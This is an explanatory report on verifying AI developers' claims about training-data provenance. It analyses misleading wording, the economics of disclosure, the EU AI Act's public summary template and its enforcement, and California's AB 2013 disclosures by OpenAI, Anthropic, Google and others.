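# Verifying what AI developers say about where their training data came from

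## What training-data claims say and how they can mislead

Training data is the text, code, images and other material from which an AI model learns. Developers, the companies and research groups that train models, make public statements about what data they used, what they left out, and the data's provenance, which means where it came from, who made it, how it was obtained and on what terms. Authors consider these statements when deciding whether to sue, and businesses when deciding whether to hand over their documents, but almost none of them can check whether the statements are true. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists the verification of training data among the field's unsolved technical problems. The European Union and California now require developers to publish summaries of their training data, so the number of such statements is growing.

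### How data reaches a model

Most training data, by volume, comes from web crawls, in which a program follows links from page to page and saves copies. Some developers run their own crawlers. Others download a collection assembled by a university, a nonprofit or a few volunteers, often from older collections. Developers also buy licences from publishers and platforms, keep some of what people type into their products, pay contractors to write examples, and generate synthetic data, which is produced by another AI model. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) quotes the statement that OpenAI posted to comply with California's law. The statement covers this whole range in two sentences, listing public data, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data.

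Engineers then filter the data with programs that remove duplicates, spam, pages in the wrong language and sometimes personal details. The remaining text is used for pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, in which a language model learns to predict the next piece of text. The developer then fine-tunes the model on smaller datasets chosen to shape its behaviour. Anthropic has described one form of fine-tuning in which the model writes several answers to the same prompt and human reviewers grade them for helpfulness, safety and accuracy.

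Each of these steps can remove information about a document's provenance. A web page's licence notice is often in the footer, which the software that extracts the text may discard. A novel from a pirate site arrives as a plain file with no record of the site. By the time a document reaches the model, it is a string of numbers that doesn't show whether the author agreed to its use. A developer can therefore, in good faith, not know where its own data came from.

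### Four kinds of claim

An inclusion claim is a statement that the developer used some material. For example, OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*, a page for corporate customers, states that the company's models learn from publicly available material on the internet and from data that partners supply. An exclusion claim is a statement that the developer did not use some kind of data. A process claim describes how the developer collected or treated the data, as when OpenAI says it takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training sets. A quantity claim gives a size or a share, such as the number of words in the training data or the percentage of it under licence.

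Training-data claims differ greatly in how an outsider could test them. A verifier (any outsider who checks a claim, whether a regulator, an auditor, a court, a researcher or a rights holder) can establish an inclusion claim by showing that a single document was in the data. Process claims are harder to check because the process leaves less evidence. As Shen and colleagues point out, questioning a model cannot reveal whether the people in its data gave consent, or whether the developer truthfully reported what it paid the workers who labelled the data. To check a quantity, a verifier needs the files themselves and an agreement on what counts as one item.

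Exclusion claims, such as "we used no pirated books", are the hardest to verify. A single pirated book refutes the claim, but a sample without any does not confirm it. Suppose a training set holds one billion documents, including a thousand of the kind the developer says it left out. A verifier who draws 10,000 documents at random has about a 1 percent chance of finding any of them, and needs about three million draws for a 95 percent chance. This assumes that the developer has handed over the real set. If somebody removed the thousand documents from the copy before the inspection, no amount of sampling will find them. To confirm an exclusion claim, a verifier needs the full record and some reason to believe that it is complete.

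Some exclusion claims look like inclusion claims. "Trained only on licensed data" means that no unlicensed data was used, while "trained on licensed data" would be true even if the developer had used just one licensed photograph. A hurried reader may not notice when the "only" is missing.

### One sentence, word by word

The invented but typical claim "We do not train on customer data by default" can be true in every word and still leave most readers with a false belief. Such strategically precise wording is more useful to a developer than a lie, because it is harder to sue over what readers wrongly infer than over a false statement.

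A promise not to train on customer data depends on what "customer" means. In ordinary speech, anyone who uses a product is a customer, but a developer may mean only businesses that have signed a contract with it. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* limits the promise to commercial products and directs people on the Free, Pro and Max plans to a separate article. OpenAI's enterprise privacy page says "We do not train our models on your data by default", referring to the inputs and outputs of its business, education and healthcare products and its API. To their credit, both companies state the scope on the same page as the promise. But when a sales slide or news story repeats the promise without the scope, someone with a free account may wrongly think it covers their data.

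"Data" might cover only what the customer typed, or it might also cover the model's replies, the ratings and the usage logs. Anthropic and OpenAI both name inputs and outputs, so their promises are firmer than the invented one. Anthropic makes an exception for feedback, so a commercial customer who presses the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button may be supplying the conversation for training.

It is less clear whether training on data derived from customer data counts as training on customer data. For example, a developer could have one model read customers' conversations and write similar questions, then train another model on those questions. Its lawyers could plausibly deny that it had trained on customer data. They could also deny it if the developer listed the topics customers complain about most often and used the list to decide what its contractors should write.

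The sentence also omits what is being trained. Most readers will think of pretraining the flagship chatbot, but a developer might keep customers' text out of pretraining and still use it for fine-tuning, or to train a small separate model that detects abusive requests. An older version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* had an exception of this sort, which let the company use flagged conversations to train models for its trust and safety team. Anthropic's notice on model training also lists conversations flagged for breaking its usage policy as a source of training data, along with feedback and chats from users who opted in. A developer might also test two versions of a model on customers' questions and ship the better one. Engineers would not call this training, but the questions still influence which version goes on sale.

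A claim that begins "We do not" is in the present tense, so it doesn't commit the developer to anything about a model it trained last year and still sells. "We" may also not cover a reseller or contractor that handles the same text.

The remaining phrase, "by default", matters most. A default holds only until someone changes a setting. Anthropic promises not to train on a commercial customer's chats unless the customer joins its Development Partner Program, but an employee of a company that joined might never hear of it. The developer can also change the default itself. *Anthropic users face a new choice*, a news report, describes one such change. Anthropic had not used consumer chats for model training, but it decided to train on the chats and coding sessions of users who did not opt out. It also decided to keep those users' data for five years, having previously told consumers that it would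 normally delete their conversations within 30 days. A user who had read only the earlier policy would have been wrong about the default from the day the new one took effect.

### Levels of disclosure, and two ways to fall short

More disclosure would close some of these gaps, but developers can use the word "disclosure" for very different things. Shen and colleagues sort disclosures by what the developer hands over. The right-hand column below gives a question that readers could answer with each level of disclosure, if the disclosure is true.

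| Level | What the developer provides | A question it could answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | A description of the datasets: sources, size, processing, presence of personal or copyrighted material | Does the data include any personal information? |
| 1b | A description of the supply chain: vendors, licences, consent, workers | Did the developer buy a licence? |
| 2a | A yes or no for any item that someone asks about | Is my book in there? |
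| 2b | Part of the data, or the prompts that generated synthetic data | Does a large random sample look like the population the model will serve? |
| 2c | All of the data for one or more stages | Is a given kind of material absent from those stages? |

Level 1 does not tell an author or a private citizen whether her novel or name is in the data. For that she needs the item-by-item answers of level 2a, and Shen and colleagues find no current policy that mandates them. Even those answers depend on trust. A "no" from the developer's query service is another exclusion claim, and the only way to check the service is to compare its answers with the underlying data, which requires level 2c.

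A disclosure at any level can fall short on accuracy, which is whether the developer used everything it disclosed, or on completeness, which is whether it disclosed everything it used. (Shen and colleagues borrow the statistical terms precision and recall.) If a developer trained on twelve datasets and lists ten of them, the list is perfectly accurate and 83 percent complete. But if the missing two are collections of pirated books, a novelist can't use the list to find out whether those collections included her work. This is selective disclosure, in which the developer reports true facts that look good and omits the rest. A developer could also list a thousand sources when it used only twelve of them, which would make the list complete but mostly inaccurate. Shen and colleagues compare this to the labelling of sesame in American food, where producers began to report sesame more often because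 they were less likely to face a penalty for over-reporting. They expect similar evasions in AI, such as lists of thousands of sources in no order of importance, or a phrase like "publicly available online content" that fits nearly anything.

The accuracy of a training-data list is easier to test than its completeness. To test accuracy, a verifier can take items from the list and use statistical methods called membership tests to examine whether the model treats them as more familiar than comparable text it has never seen. To test completeness, the verifier must first guess what is missing. An author can ask about her own book, and a newspaper about its own archive, but this approach misses any dataset that no verifier suspects exists.

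Whether a text counts as being "in" a training set depends in good part on the rule used to match it. Shen and colleagues describe an inspector who searches a training set for exact strings of words. This inspector will miss a paraphrase, a translation or a copy full of typing errors. A language model can also produce a passage word for word that no document in its training data contained, so its output can wrongly suggest that the passage was there.

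### What readers should conclude from silence

Developers may not need to be forced to disclose where their training data came from. If readers assume the worst about whatever a developer leaves out, developers with good data will disclose it to avoid suspicion. Two economists worked out this argument in 1981. One of them, Grossman, illustrated it with boxes of apples in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*. A box holds zero to 100 apples, and the seller knows how many. The seller cannot lie but may be vague. A buyer who sees no label should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have written "at least three". By the same logic, the buyer should read "at least six" as exactly six. The seller prints the true number because a seller who can foresee this gains nothing by being vague.

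The same argument applies to training data. Suppose three developers, A, B and C, have licences for 90, 50 and 10 percent of their data. Buyers know the three figures but not which developer each belongs to, and they will pay one dollar for each percentage point they expect to be licensed. If no developer publishes its figure, each sells at the average, $50. A can do better by publishing its figure and charging $90. Buyers will then pay B and C only $30, the average for those two, so B publishes as well and gets $50. Buyers can now work out that C's figure is 10 percent, so C gets $10 whether or not it publishes.

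Economists call this unravelling, and the result depends heavily on its assumptions. Grossman assumed a seller who cannot lie and a buyer who can check the facts afterwards at no cost. As he noted, the weight of a diamond meets that condition, but a promise that the product will make the buyer happy does not. Most claims about training data are closer to the second case because, although the facts are definite enough, the buyer never gets to check them.

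Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, derived full disclosure in a similar way, using a model in which a salesman may conceal facts but cannot misstate them. As he acknowledged, the result requires that the buyer be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Outsiders to AI training cannot verify such a claim of completeness. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman then reports as many of the most favourable facts as the buyer can take in, and the buyer can infer only that the rest are no better than the weakest of those he heard. Readers of a summary of a training set with billions of documents are always in this position.

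Milgrom mentioned but did not analyse the case in which the buyer cannot tell how much the seller knows. This case fits AI developers fairly well, since many of them scraped the web without keeping track of licences. Suppose there are many developers, split equally among types A, B and C, and half of each type have no records and so cannot publish a figure. Developers of types A and B that have records still publish. A silent developer is now three times as likely to be one without records, whose data is worth $50 on average, as a C that is hiding its 10 percent figure. The buyer should therefore pay (3 × 50 + 10) / 4, or $40. Type C data now sells for four times its worth, and a C without records has good reason not to start keeping them.

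Disclosure may also invite lawsuits, because a developer that names its sources tells their owners whom to sue. Shen and colleagues argue that a developer might rationally break a disclosure rule rather than expose itself to a copyright or privacy case. If publishing costs each of the three original developers $25 in expected legal trouble, A still publishes and keeps $65. B would keep only $25 by publishing, so it stays silent along with C and collects $30. Buyers can then no longer tell B, whose data is middling, from C, whose data is the worst.

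All of this assumes that buyers reason like economists. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested that assumption in a laboratory game, where a sender could disclose or withhold private information before a receiver acted. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the unfavourable. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were correct on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about undisclosed information, at least without repeated feedback.

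The problem is worse in AI because buyers get less feedback. Someone who buys a half-empty box of apples finds out the same evening and is warier next time, but a company that buys access to a model may go years without learning what it was trained on, and nothing corrects its trust in the meantime. Professional buyers with lawyers may well be harder to fool than players in a laboratory game, but a developer doesn't need to fool all of them. If half of C's buyers assume that a silent developer is average, C gets $50 from them and $10 from the others, so it still earns more by staying silent.

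Grossman's rule for "at least six" can be applied to the invented sentence about customer data. A sceptic thinks of a stronger sentence the developer could have written, such as "no model of ours, at any stage, has learned from anything that any user typed", and assumes it is false until shown otherwise. This is sound advice but slightly unfair, because the seller in Grossman's model always knows the number of apples and has no innocent reason to be vague. A real developer may avoid the stronger sentence because its engineers can't vouch for every file, or because its lawyers don't want to bind the company for next year. Readers therefore can't tell from the wording alone whether a developer has something to hide.

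### Five questions for any way of checking

Laws, certificates, lawsuits and technical tests are all attempts to check training-data claims that buyers cannot check themselves. The following questions help to compare these methods.

1. Who defines the terms? A developer that decides for itself what "customer", "train" and "licensed" mean can keep almost any promise.

2. Must the developer report everything? A duty to be accurate leaves selective disclosure untouched, because every item on a selective list is true.

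3. Who chooses what the verifier checks? An inspector who draws files at random from the full store can estimate how common a problem is. One who examines a sample that the developer prepared learns mainly about the developer's taste in samples.

4. Is any of the evidence independent of the developer? A vendor's invoices, a former employee's testimony and the behaviour of the finished model are all harder for the developer to arrange than a document it wrote itself.

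5. What follows from a false or vague answer? American nutrition labels, which inspired many proposals for AI disclosure, are a warning on this point. Shen and colleagues recount that the Food and Drug Administration took random samples in 1994 and found that 48 percent of products misstated their content of vitamins A and C. The agency later gave up random sampling, as did the Department of Agriculture, and between 1998 and 2008 it obtained two court injunctions over misleading labels. Vagueness needs a penalty as much as falsehood does. If a developer risks a fine for a false answer and nothing for an empty one, it will give the empty one.

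## The European Union's public summary of training content

Since August 2025, any company that puts a new general-purpose AI model on the European market has had to publish a summary of its training data. General-purpose models, like those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, can do many different tasks. Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed summary" and leaves the format to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the resulting form and notes on how to fill it in.

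Under the Act's preamble, the summary should help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, but it should also be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". These aims conflict. A novelist enforcing her rights needs to know whether her own novel was used, but the Commission decided that naming individual works would go beyond a summary.

The Commission was stricter about scope, requiring developers to cover every stage of training and all types of data, whether or not anyone holds rights in it. They must therefore include even datasets they used only for fine-tuning. Developers that give their models away must publish a summary too. The summary doesn't have to cover material that a finished model retrieves while answering a question, unless the model continues to learn from it.

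### The form, field by field

In the first part of the form, the developer identifies itself and the model and gives the date the model went on the market. A company that has modified someone else's model names the original and reports only the data it added. The developer also describes the types of content and the languages in its data, and gives the month it last collected data.

The developer then ticks a size band for each medium. For text, the bands are under 1 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. The middle band's upper limit is 10,000 times its lower limit. Maynard, in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, compared the summaries available in July 2026 and found a small free model from Hugging Face in the same text band as Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

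The second part covers the sources of the data, starting with public datasets. A third party compiled these, and anyone can download them free. One example is the snapshots of the web that the nonprofit Common Crawl publishes. The developer must name and link to every "large" public dataset, meaning one that exceeds 3 percent of the public data it used in that medium. It describes the others in general terms.

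No more than 33 datasets can each exceed 3 percent of a total, so the list for any medium will be short. It may also omit a pirated collection that contains a novelist's books. If a developer's public text datasets total 10 trillion tokens, the threshold is 300 billion. A pirated collection of 200,000 novels, at about 130,000 tokens each, holds 26 billion, so it would have to be more than eleven times larger before the developer had to name it.

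The Commission's form does define a public dataset, so Maynard is not quite right to complain that the Commission never defined "publicly available". But the definition depends on whether people can download the data for free, not on whether the authors agreed, and the Commission itself warns that someone may still hold rights in free data.

A developer that licensed private datasets from rights holders ticks "yes" and says whether the data was text, images, audio or video. It doesn't have to name the sellers or give amounts. The Commission's reason is that the rights holders already know about the licences because they signed the contracts. This is true, but a buyer still can't tell how much of the data was under licence. The three imaginary developers from the previous section, with licences for 90, 50 and 10 percent of their data, would all tick the same box. For private datasets from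 other sources, such as data brokers, the developer names the main ones only if their use is already public knowledge, and otherwise describes them.

A developer that crawled web pages itself, or had somebody crawl on its behalf, must name the crawlers and give their purpose, their behaviour at paywalls and similar barriers, and the period of collection. It must also list the domain names in the top 10 percent by amount of content taken. Small and medium-sized firms list the top 5 percent or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer. MLex, in *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, reported uncertainty about the scope of the 10 percent rule. On the plainest reading, a developer that crawled 20 million domains would rank them by the amount of content taken and publish the top two million. That list would probably include a national newspaper but not a poet's small website.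 If the poet posts on a large blogging platform instead, she might find the platform's name but would learn nothing about her own pages.

The domain list also doesn't have to cover pages from Common Crawl, because they count as a public dataset. A developer that gets all its web text from there therefore doesn't have to list any domains. An outsider could still look up the contents of the Common Crawl snapshot it used, but only if the developer identifies the snapshot.

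For domains that aren't on the list, the Commission recommends that developers tell rights holders, on request, whether they scraped and used a given site. This would come close to the item-by-item answers of level 2a, but it is voluntary.

The section on user data has two yes-or-no questions, one about people's interactions with the AI model and one about the developer's other products, such as email or social media. The section does not cover data that customers supply to fine-tune a model for a specific purpose.

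For synthetic data, the developer names any model on the market that it used as a generator. If it used an unreleased model, it may also have to describe that model's training data. The Commission added this second requirement to prevent evasion. Without it, a developer could train a private model on pirated novels, have it write millions of stories, and train the public model on those stories.

The last box covers every other source, such as printed books that the developer scanned or examples that contractors wrote. This guards well against selective disclosure, because every source belongs somewhere on the form and a developer that omits one has filed a false summary. But developers can fill in many of the boxes with very general descriptions, which weakens the safeguard.

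The third part of the form covers how the developer handles data. EU copyright law lets companies copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, unless the rights holder has opted out. The developer describes how it finds and respects these opt-outs. It also describes in general terms how it kept out illegal material, such as child sexual abuse images, terrorist content and works used without permission.

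### Trade secrets

The Commission asks for no more than this mainly because developers have trade secrets to protect. They don't have to publish the exact mix of their sources or explain how they curate them. The argument is strongest for the mix, since a competitor that knew the proportions could copy them. It is weaker for the total share of data under licence, from which a competitor would learn fairly little, though a buyer would learn quite a lot. Open Future, an advocacy group that had drafted its own version of the form, wanted precise figures for the size and composition of datasets. In *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, it complained that the Commission had settled for broad ranges.

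More detail about a dataset's contents might still leave out important information. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that the public also needs to see the practices, standards and rationales behind the dataset. The form covers little of this. A developer must describe how it removes illegal content, but not how it selects data to make the model more capable. Readers might learn that a model was trained on online forums without learning why the developer kept some forums and dropped others.

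### Deadlines, fines and checks

The duty to publish took effect on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. Developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. If they can't recover some of the information despite their best efforts, they must state and justify the gap, which helps buyers tell missing records from hidden ones. Developers that continue training a model must update its summary every six months, or sooner after a significant change.

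The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million for companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €10 billion therefore faces a fine of at most €300 million. It may still prefer to be vague if it expects to lose more than that in copyright claims by naming a dataset.

Martino Lena (2026) writes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that in August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand documents, run its own evaluations of models and request corrective measures through the AI Office. Under the notice, developers must fill in the summary form in good faith, accurately and comprehensively, and the Office may verify that they have done so.

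The AI Office will supervise the summaries "without performing a work-by-work assessment", and it won't check whether a developer used specific content. A novelist who suspects that her book is hidden behind a vague description can't have the Office look for it. The Commission refers her to mediation and the courts, where she must find her own evidence, which is why some lawmakers have proposed a presumption that the work was used. The Office may compare a summary with the developer's internal records, but it doesn't have to, and the developer wrote those records too.

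### The first year, without penalties

For most of the first year the largest developers didn't use the form. In December 2025, Open Future criticised the release of GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Mistral 3 without meaningful summaries (*5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*). In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for summaries from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI and found none (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv that they were still working to understand the requirements, and Mistral didn't reply. In March, Tech Policy Press reported that the leading developers still hadn't published any summaries using the form (*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*).

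Blankvoort and colleagues did find four summaries from smaller organisations, along with a Microsoft document that followed roughly the same layout. To grade them, the researchers broke the form into 242 checks, which they call metrics. Each check earned one point, half a point or nothing, and important fields carried more weight. The checks on clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness made up a transparency score, while those on how easily people could obtain and understand the document made up a usefulness score.

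| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A (92.9%) | A+ (97.1%) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | B+ (87.0%) | A (94.7%) |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | B+ (82.5%) | B+ (86.0%) |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | B+ (88.0%) | C+ (71.1%) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D (33.3%) | F (24.5%) |

These grades suggest that the form is not too hard to fill in, since a Swiss public project and a Polish volunteer group both did it better than Microsoft. In response to the form's question about public data, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information", though Blankvoort and colleagues weren't sure that Microsoft meant the document as its official summary. But the comparison is slightly unfair to large companies. An open project has fewer secrets to protect and fewer reasons to fear a lawsuit, and Bria reported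 using only licensed data, about which the Commission asks for very little detail.

The scoring also has weaknesses. Blankvoort and colleagues counted optional fields as mandatory, to reward developers that volunteered more, so a developer could meet every legal requirement and still lose marks. One evaluator scored each summary and a second verified the scores. The two recorded no disagreements, but this would be stronger evidence that the scores are reliable if they had scored independently.

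Most importantly, a high grade doesn't mean that a summary is true, because the graders had no training data to compare it with. The AI Accountability Lab, the research group at Trinity College Dublin where Blankvoort and Pandit work, deducted marks for correctness in its assessment *GPT-5.5* (2026) when dates were inexact or in the wrong format. It gave OpenAI full marks for correctness on private datasets, user data and synthetic data, where only OpenAI knows the facts.

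The method could even give a high score for a false answer. If a developer answers "no" to a question, the follow-up fields no longer count toward the score. SmolLM3 and Apertus scored 100 percent for transparency on crawled data, a section in which almost none of the fields applied to them. There is no reason to doubt those answers, but a developer that crawled much of the web and denied it could get the same score.

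### After the deadline

The larger developers began to publish summaries as enforcement approached. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) is dated 2 July 2026, and OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July, three days before fines became possible. Neither company had published a summary during the year when the law required one but carried no penalties, so the prospect of a fine probably prompted them to publish.

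In August the lab published a new count in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). It found 39 summaries and graded 38 of them. Most got a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. By its preliminary analysis, another 20 models needed a summary but lacked one. Some of those 20 are open to dispute. For example, OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the lab accepts that Sol may not need its own if OpenAI built it from Luna.

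The lab found the same kinds of vagueness in many summaries. Most developers named Common Crawl as a source without identifying the snapshot, so nobody could look up which pages the snapshot contained. No developer named the websites it crawled. Optional fields count towards the grades, so a C doesn't prove that a developer broke the law, but the domain list is required.

The lab also reported that xAI's section on illegal content mentioned no measure to remove child sexual abuse material. Other answers were worded evasively. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain methods to filter out illegal content, which would be true even if it had never used them. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes its crawler as respecting websites' instructions "where appropriate", and Anthropic decides what is appropriate.

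Google published a single summary for what it calls the Gemini 3 Pro family of models. The Commission allows a shared summary if its contents would be identical for every model it covers. The lab thinks Google's models differ too much to share one, and points out that Anthropic and Mistral published separate summaries for models in the same family, often with important differences between the summaries.

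Even finding the summaries took the lab a lot of work. OpenAI links to its own from a general help page about the AI Act, and the lab found Google's, Anthropic's and Mistral's partly by accident. There is no official register, although Blankvoort and colleagues have proposed that the AI Office host one. Readers can also miss revisions. The lab graded a GPT-5.5 summary last updated on 26 June, but a copy of OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) dated 29 July is still labelled "v1".

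The Commission took its first enforcement step in the last week of August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that it asked more than 30 AI companies to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the companies included developers that had not published the form or had not answered earlier informal questions. A company that ignores a formal request can expect a second one, and then a fine. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI didn't immediately respond when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) covered a case about security incidents, not training data.

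By early December, the AI Accountability Lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, had grown to 80 summaries, and the lab judged that 46 models were missing one. In August the lab had found only one Chinese developer with a summary, MiniMax. ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent have since published summaries too. They may have done so because of the Commission's letters, though the timing alone doesn't prove it. The quality of the summaries has improved less than their number. Only six of the 64 graded summaries have an A or A+ for transparency, all from European developers. Every graded summary from OpenAI has a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness.

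### The summary for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) dates from 2 September, a month after enforcement began and a week after news of the Commission's letters. OpenAI filled in every section. Some of the answers are informative, but many others are much less useful. In the informative ones, OpenAI ticked the top size band for text, images, audio and video, named GPTBot as its crawler and listed three of its earlier models as sources of synthetic data.

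OpenAI reports using public datasets in all four media but names only Common Crawl, a source of text, and doesn't identify the snapshot. It names no public dataset of images, audio or video. Under the 3 percent rule, this can be correct only if OpenAI used at least 34 public datasets in each of those three media, because with fewer, at least one would exceed 3 percent of the total. That is possible, but OpenAI gives readers no way to check.

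The Commission's template has two boxes for licensing, "yes" and "no". OpenAI added a third, "Other (see below)", and ticked that. It explained that it enters into broad partnerships, which may include rights to display a partner's content or access to material that is not public. A publisher or buyer can't tell from this answer whether OpenAI has licensed any content for training.

The dates are also hard to interpret. OpenAI gives its period of crawling as approximately March 2013 to May 2026, but the company was founded in 2015. Either someone else collected the earliest pages, or OpenAI is dating the pages rather than the crawl. For the latest date of collection, OpenAI states that its datasets include "some data collected no later than 6 August 2026". Read literally, this sets no limit, because other data could have been collected later.

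The form requires a list of domain names, but OpenAI instead describes types of site, such as patent repositories, legal resources and "community and general-interest sites". It also states that its disclosures about the types and quantities of data apply to all later releases of the model, so they may cover training it has not yet done.

OpenAI's answers on user data show how a developer can mislead readers even with a yes-or-no answer. OpenAI answered "no" to whether it had trained the model on "user interactions with the AI model (e.g. user input and prompts)". It answered "yes" to whether it had used data from its other products, and explained that it may use people's interactions with ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, subject to their settings. People use both products by typing prompts to an AI model, so a reader who saw only the "no" could miss that OpenAI may train on those prompts.

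Both answers could be literally true. If "the AI model" means GPT-6 Astra alone, there were presumably few conversations with it to train on before its release, and conversations with earlier models count as data from another product. A reader who stopped at the first answer would conclude that OpenAI doesn't train on prompts. Careful readers can also draw the wrong conclusion. Maynard, who had gone through all the available summaries, took OpenAI's answers for GPT-5.5 to mean that it used data from ChatGPT and Codex but not logs of people's interactions with the model.

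## California's disclosure law and the xAI lawsuit

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) to publish summaries of their training data. The law resembles the EU's rule but doesn't give developers a form to fill in. Under the statutory text in the legal archive AGORA, developers must post the documentation before they offer a system to the Californian public, whether free or paid, and again before they release a substantial modification. The requirement covers systems released since January 2022. The law firm Goodwin (2026) warns that it may apply to companies much smaller than OpenAI, including those that materially modify someone else's model.

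The documentation must include a "high-level summary of the datasets" that covers twelve topics. *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog by law professors, excerpts a court order that lists them. Four topics concern origins: the datasets' sources or owners, whether the developer bought or licensed them, when it collected the data, and whether it used synthetic data. Three concern sensitive contents: material under copyright, trademark or patent; personal information; and aggregate consumer information, which describes groups of consumers without identifying anyone. The other five are the number of data points, their types, how the datasets serve the system's purpose, how the developer cleaned or processed them, and when it first used them.

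### How the wording became vaguer

The bill's original wording was stricter. Shen and colleagues traced the bill through the legislature from January 2024. Opponents soon objected that it defined key terms vaguely and gave trade secrets too little protection. In response, legislators replaced "a description" of the data with the vaguer "a high-level summary", and later let developers give the number of data points in general ranges.

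The law firm ECJ notes that the earlier standard called for a description of each dataset. Suppose a developer scraped nine datasets and licensed three. Twelve separate entries would show which datasets contain personal information. Under the present wording, the developer could argue that one paragraph about the whole collection is enough. If that paragraph says that some of the data is licensed and some includes personal information, readers can't tell whether the personal information came from the licensed datasets or the scraped ones. ECJ considers such a summary arguably contrary to the law's text and purpose. But Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) points out that the law never defines "high-level" and has no compliance mechanism or trade secret provisions.

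The lack of a template also makes the summaries hard to compare. California had already tried unstandardised disclosure in its privacy law, and Shen and colleagues recall that critics called the results "functionally useless".

The legislature didn't name an agency to enforce AB 2013 either. Shen and colleagues expect enforcement to go through California's Unfair Competition Law, a general statute that lets the state's attorney general seek up to $2,500 per violation. The maximum penalty depends on what a court would count as a violation. If each unanswered topic counts once, a developer that posts nothing would owe at most $30,000. If each Californian user counts once, a million users would raise the maximum to $2.5 billion.

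Private parties can sue under the same statute, but only if they lost money because of the missing disclosure, and they can win only restitution or a court order. A novelist would do better to sue for copyright infringement, because under this statute she would have to show that the lack of a summary cost her money, apart from any harm from the use of her book.

### What the developers posted

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all of the company's systems in five short paragraphs. Google also has a single brief statement for products ranging from Search and YouTube to Gemini. Anthropic's is longer, and Shen and colleagues rate it the most detailed of the three. In *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*, Johnston concluded that Anthropic's statement falls short of the law's minimum requirements and that those from OpenAI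 and xAI are similarly vague.

OpenAI describes the sources and owners of its data only in the broad categories listed earlier, from public data to synthetic data, and names no dataset, website or partner. Anthropic gives similar categories: public web pages, data bought from third parties, data-labelling services, users who opted in, and data it generates itself. These statements would be very hard to prove false, because a critic would have to show, for example, that OpenAI used no public data at all.

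Proving that a source is missing is almost as hard. Johnston points out that Anthropic hired Tom Turvey in 2024 to obtain "all the books in the world" for scanning, and that its list of sources has no category that obviously covers books it scanned itself. But Anthropic bought those books, so it could reply that they fall under data from "third-party providers through commercial arrangements", a category broad enough to include booksellers.

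The law requires developers to say whether their datasets include any material protected by copyright. OpenAI answers that it uses "data that may be protected by copyright", and Anthropic and Google also say "may". No evidence could refute these answers, because they would be true whether or not the data included copyrighted material. The uncertainty is also hard to believe. Copyright applies automatically to nearly any new piece of writing, so a developer that crawled the web could answer "yes" without inspecting the data.

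Google adds that it uses such datasets "under applicable licenses or pursuant to law". Somebody would have to win a case against Google to prove this false. The phrase also doesn't distinguish material that Google paid for from material it took without a licence in the belief that the law allowed it. Google is more direct about personal data, stating that some of its datasets include "aggregate consumer information and/or personal information". OpenAI says only that its data may include both. Anthropic says its data may include aggregate consumer information "to the extent such information is present", which Johnston calls trivially true.

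On the number of data points, OpenAI reports "trillions of tokens" of text, images, audio and video, while Anthropic reports "billions of tokens". Johnston compares Anthropic's figure with Llama 3, a 2024 model that Meta trained on 15 trillion tokens. Fifteen trillion is 15,000 billion, so "billions" could be literally true of a dataset that size, but most readers would imagine a far smaller one. Johnston thinks the phrase understates the total by four to six orders of magnitude. Four is plausible if readers take "billions" to mean a few billion, but six would imply at least a quadrillion tokens.

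Developers don't always keep this number secret. The software developer and blogger Willison (2026) reports that Thinking Machines trained its Inkling model on 45 trillion tokens. He found "almost nothing of interest" in the company's separate training-data documentation.

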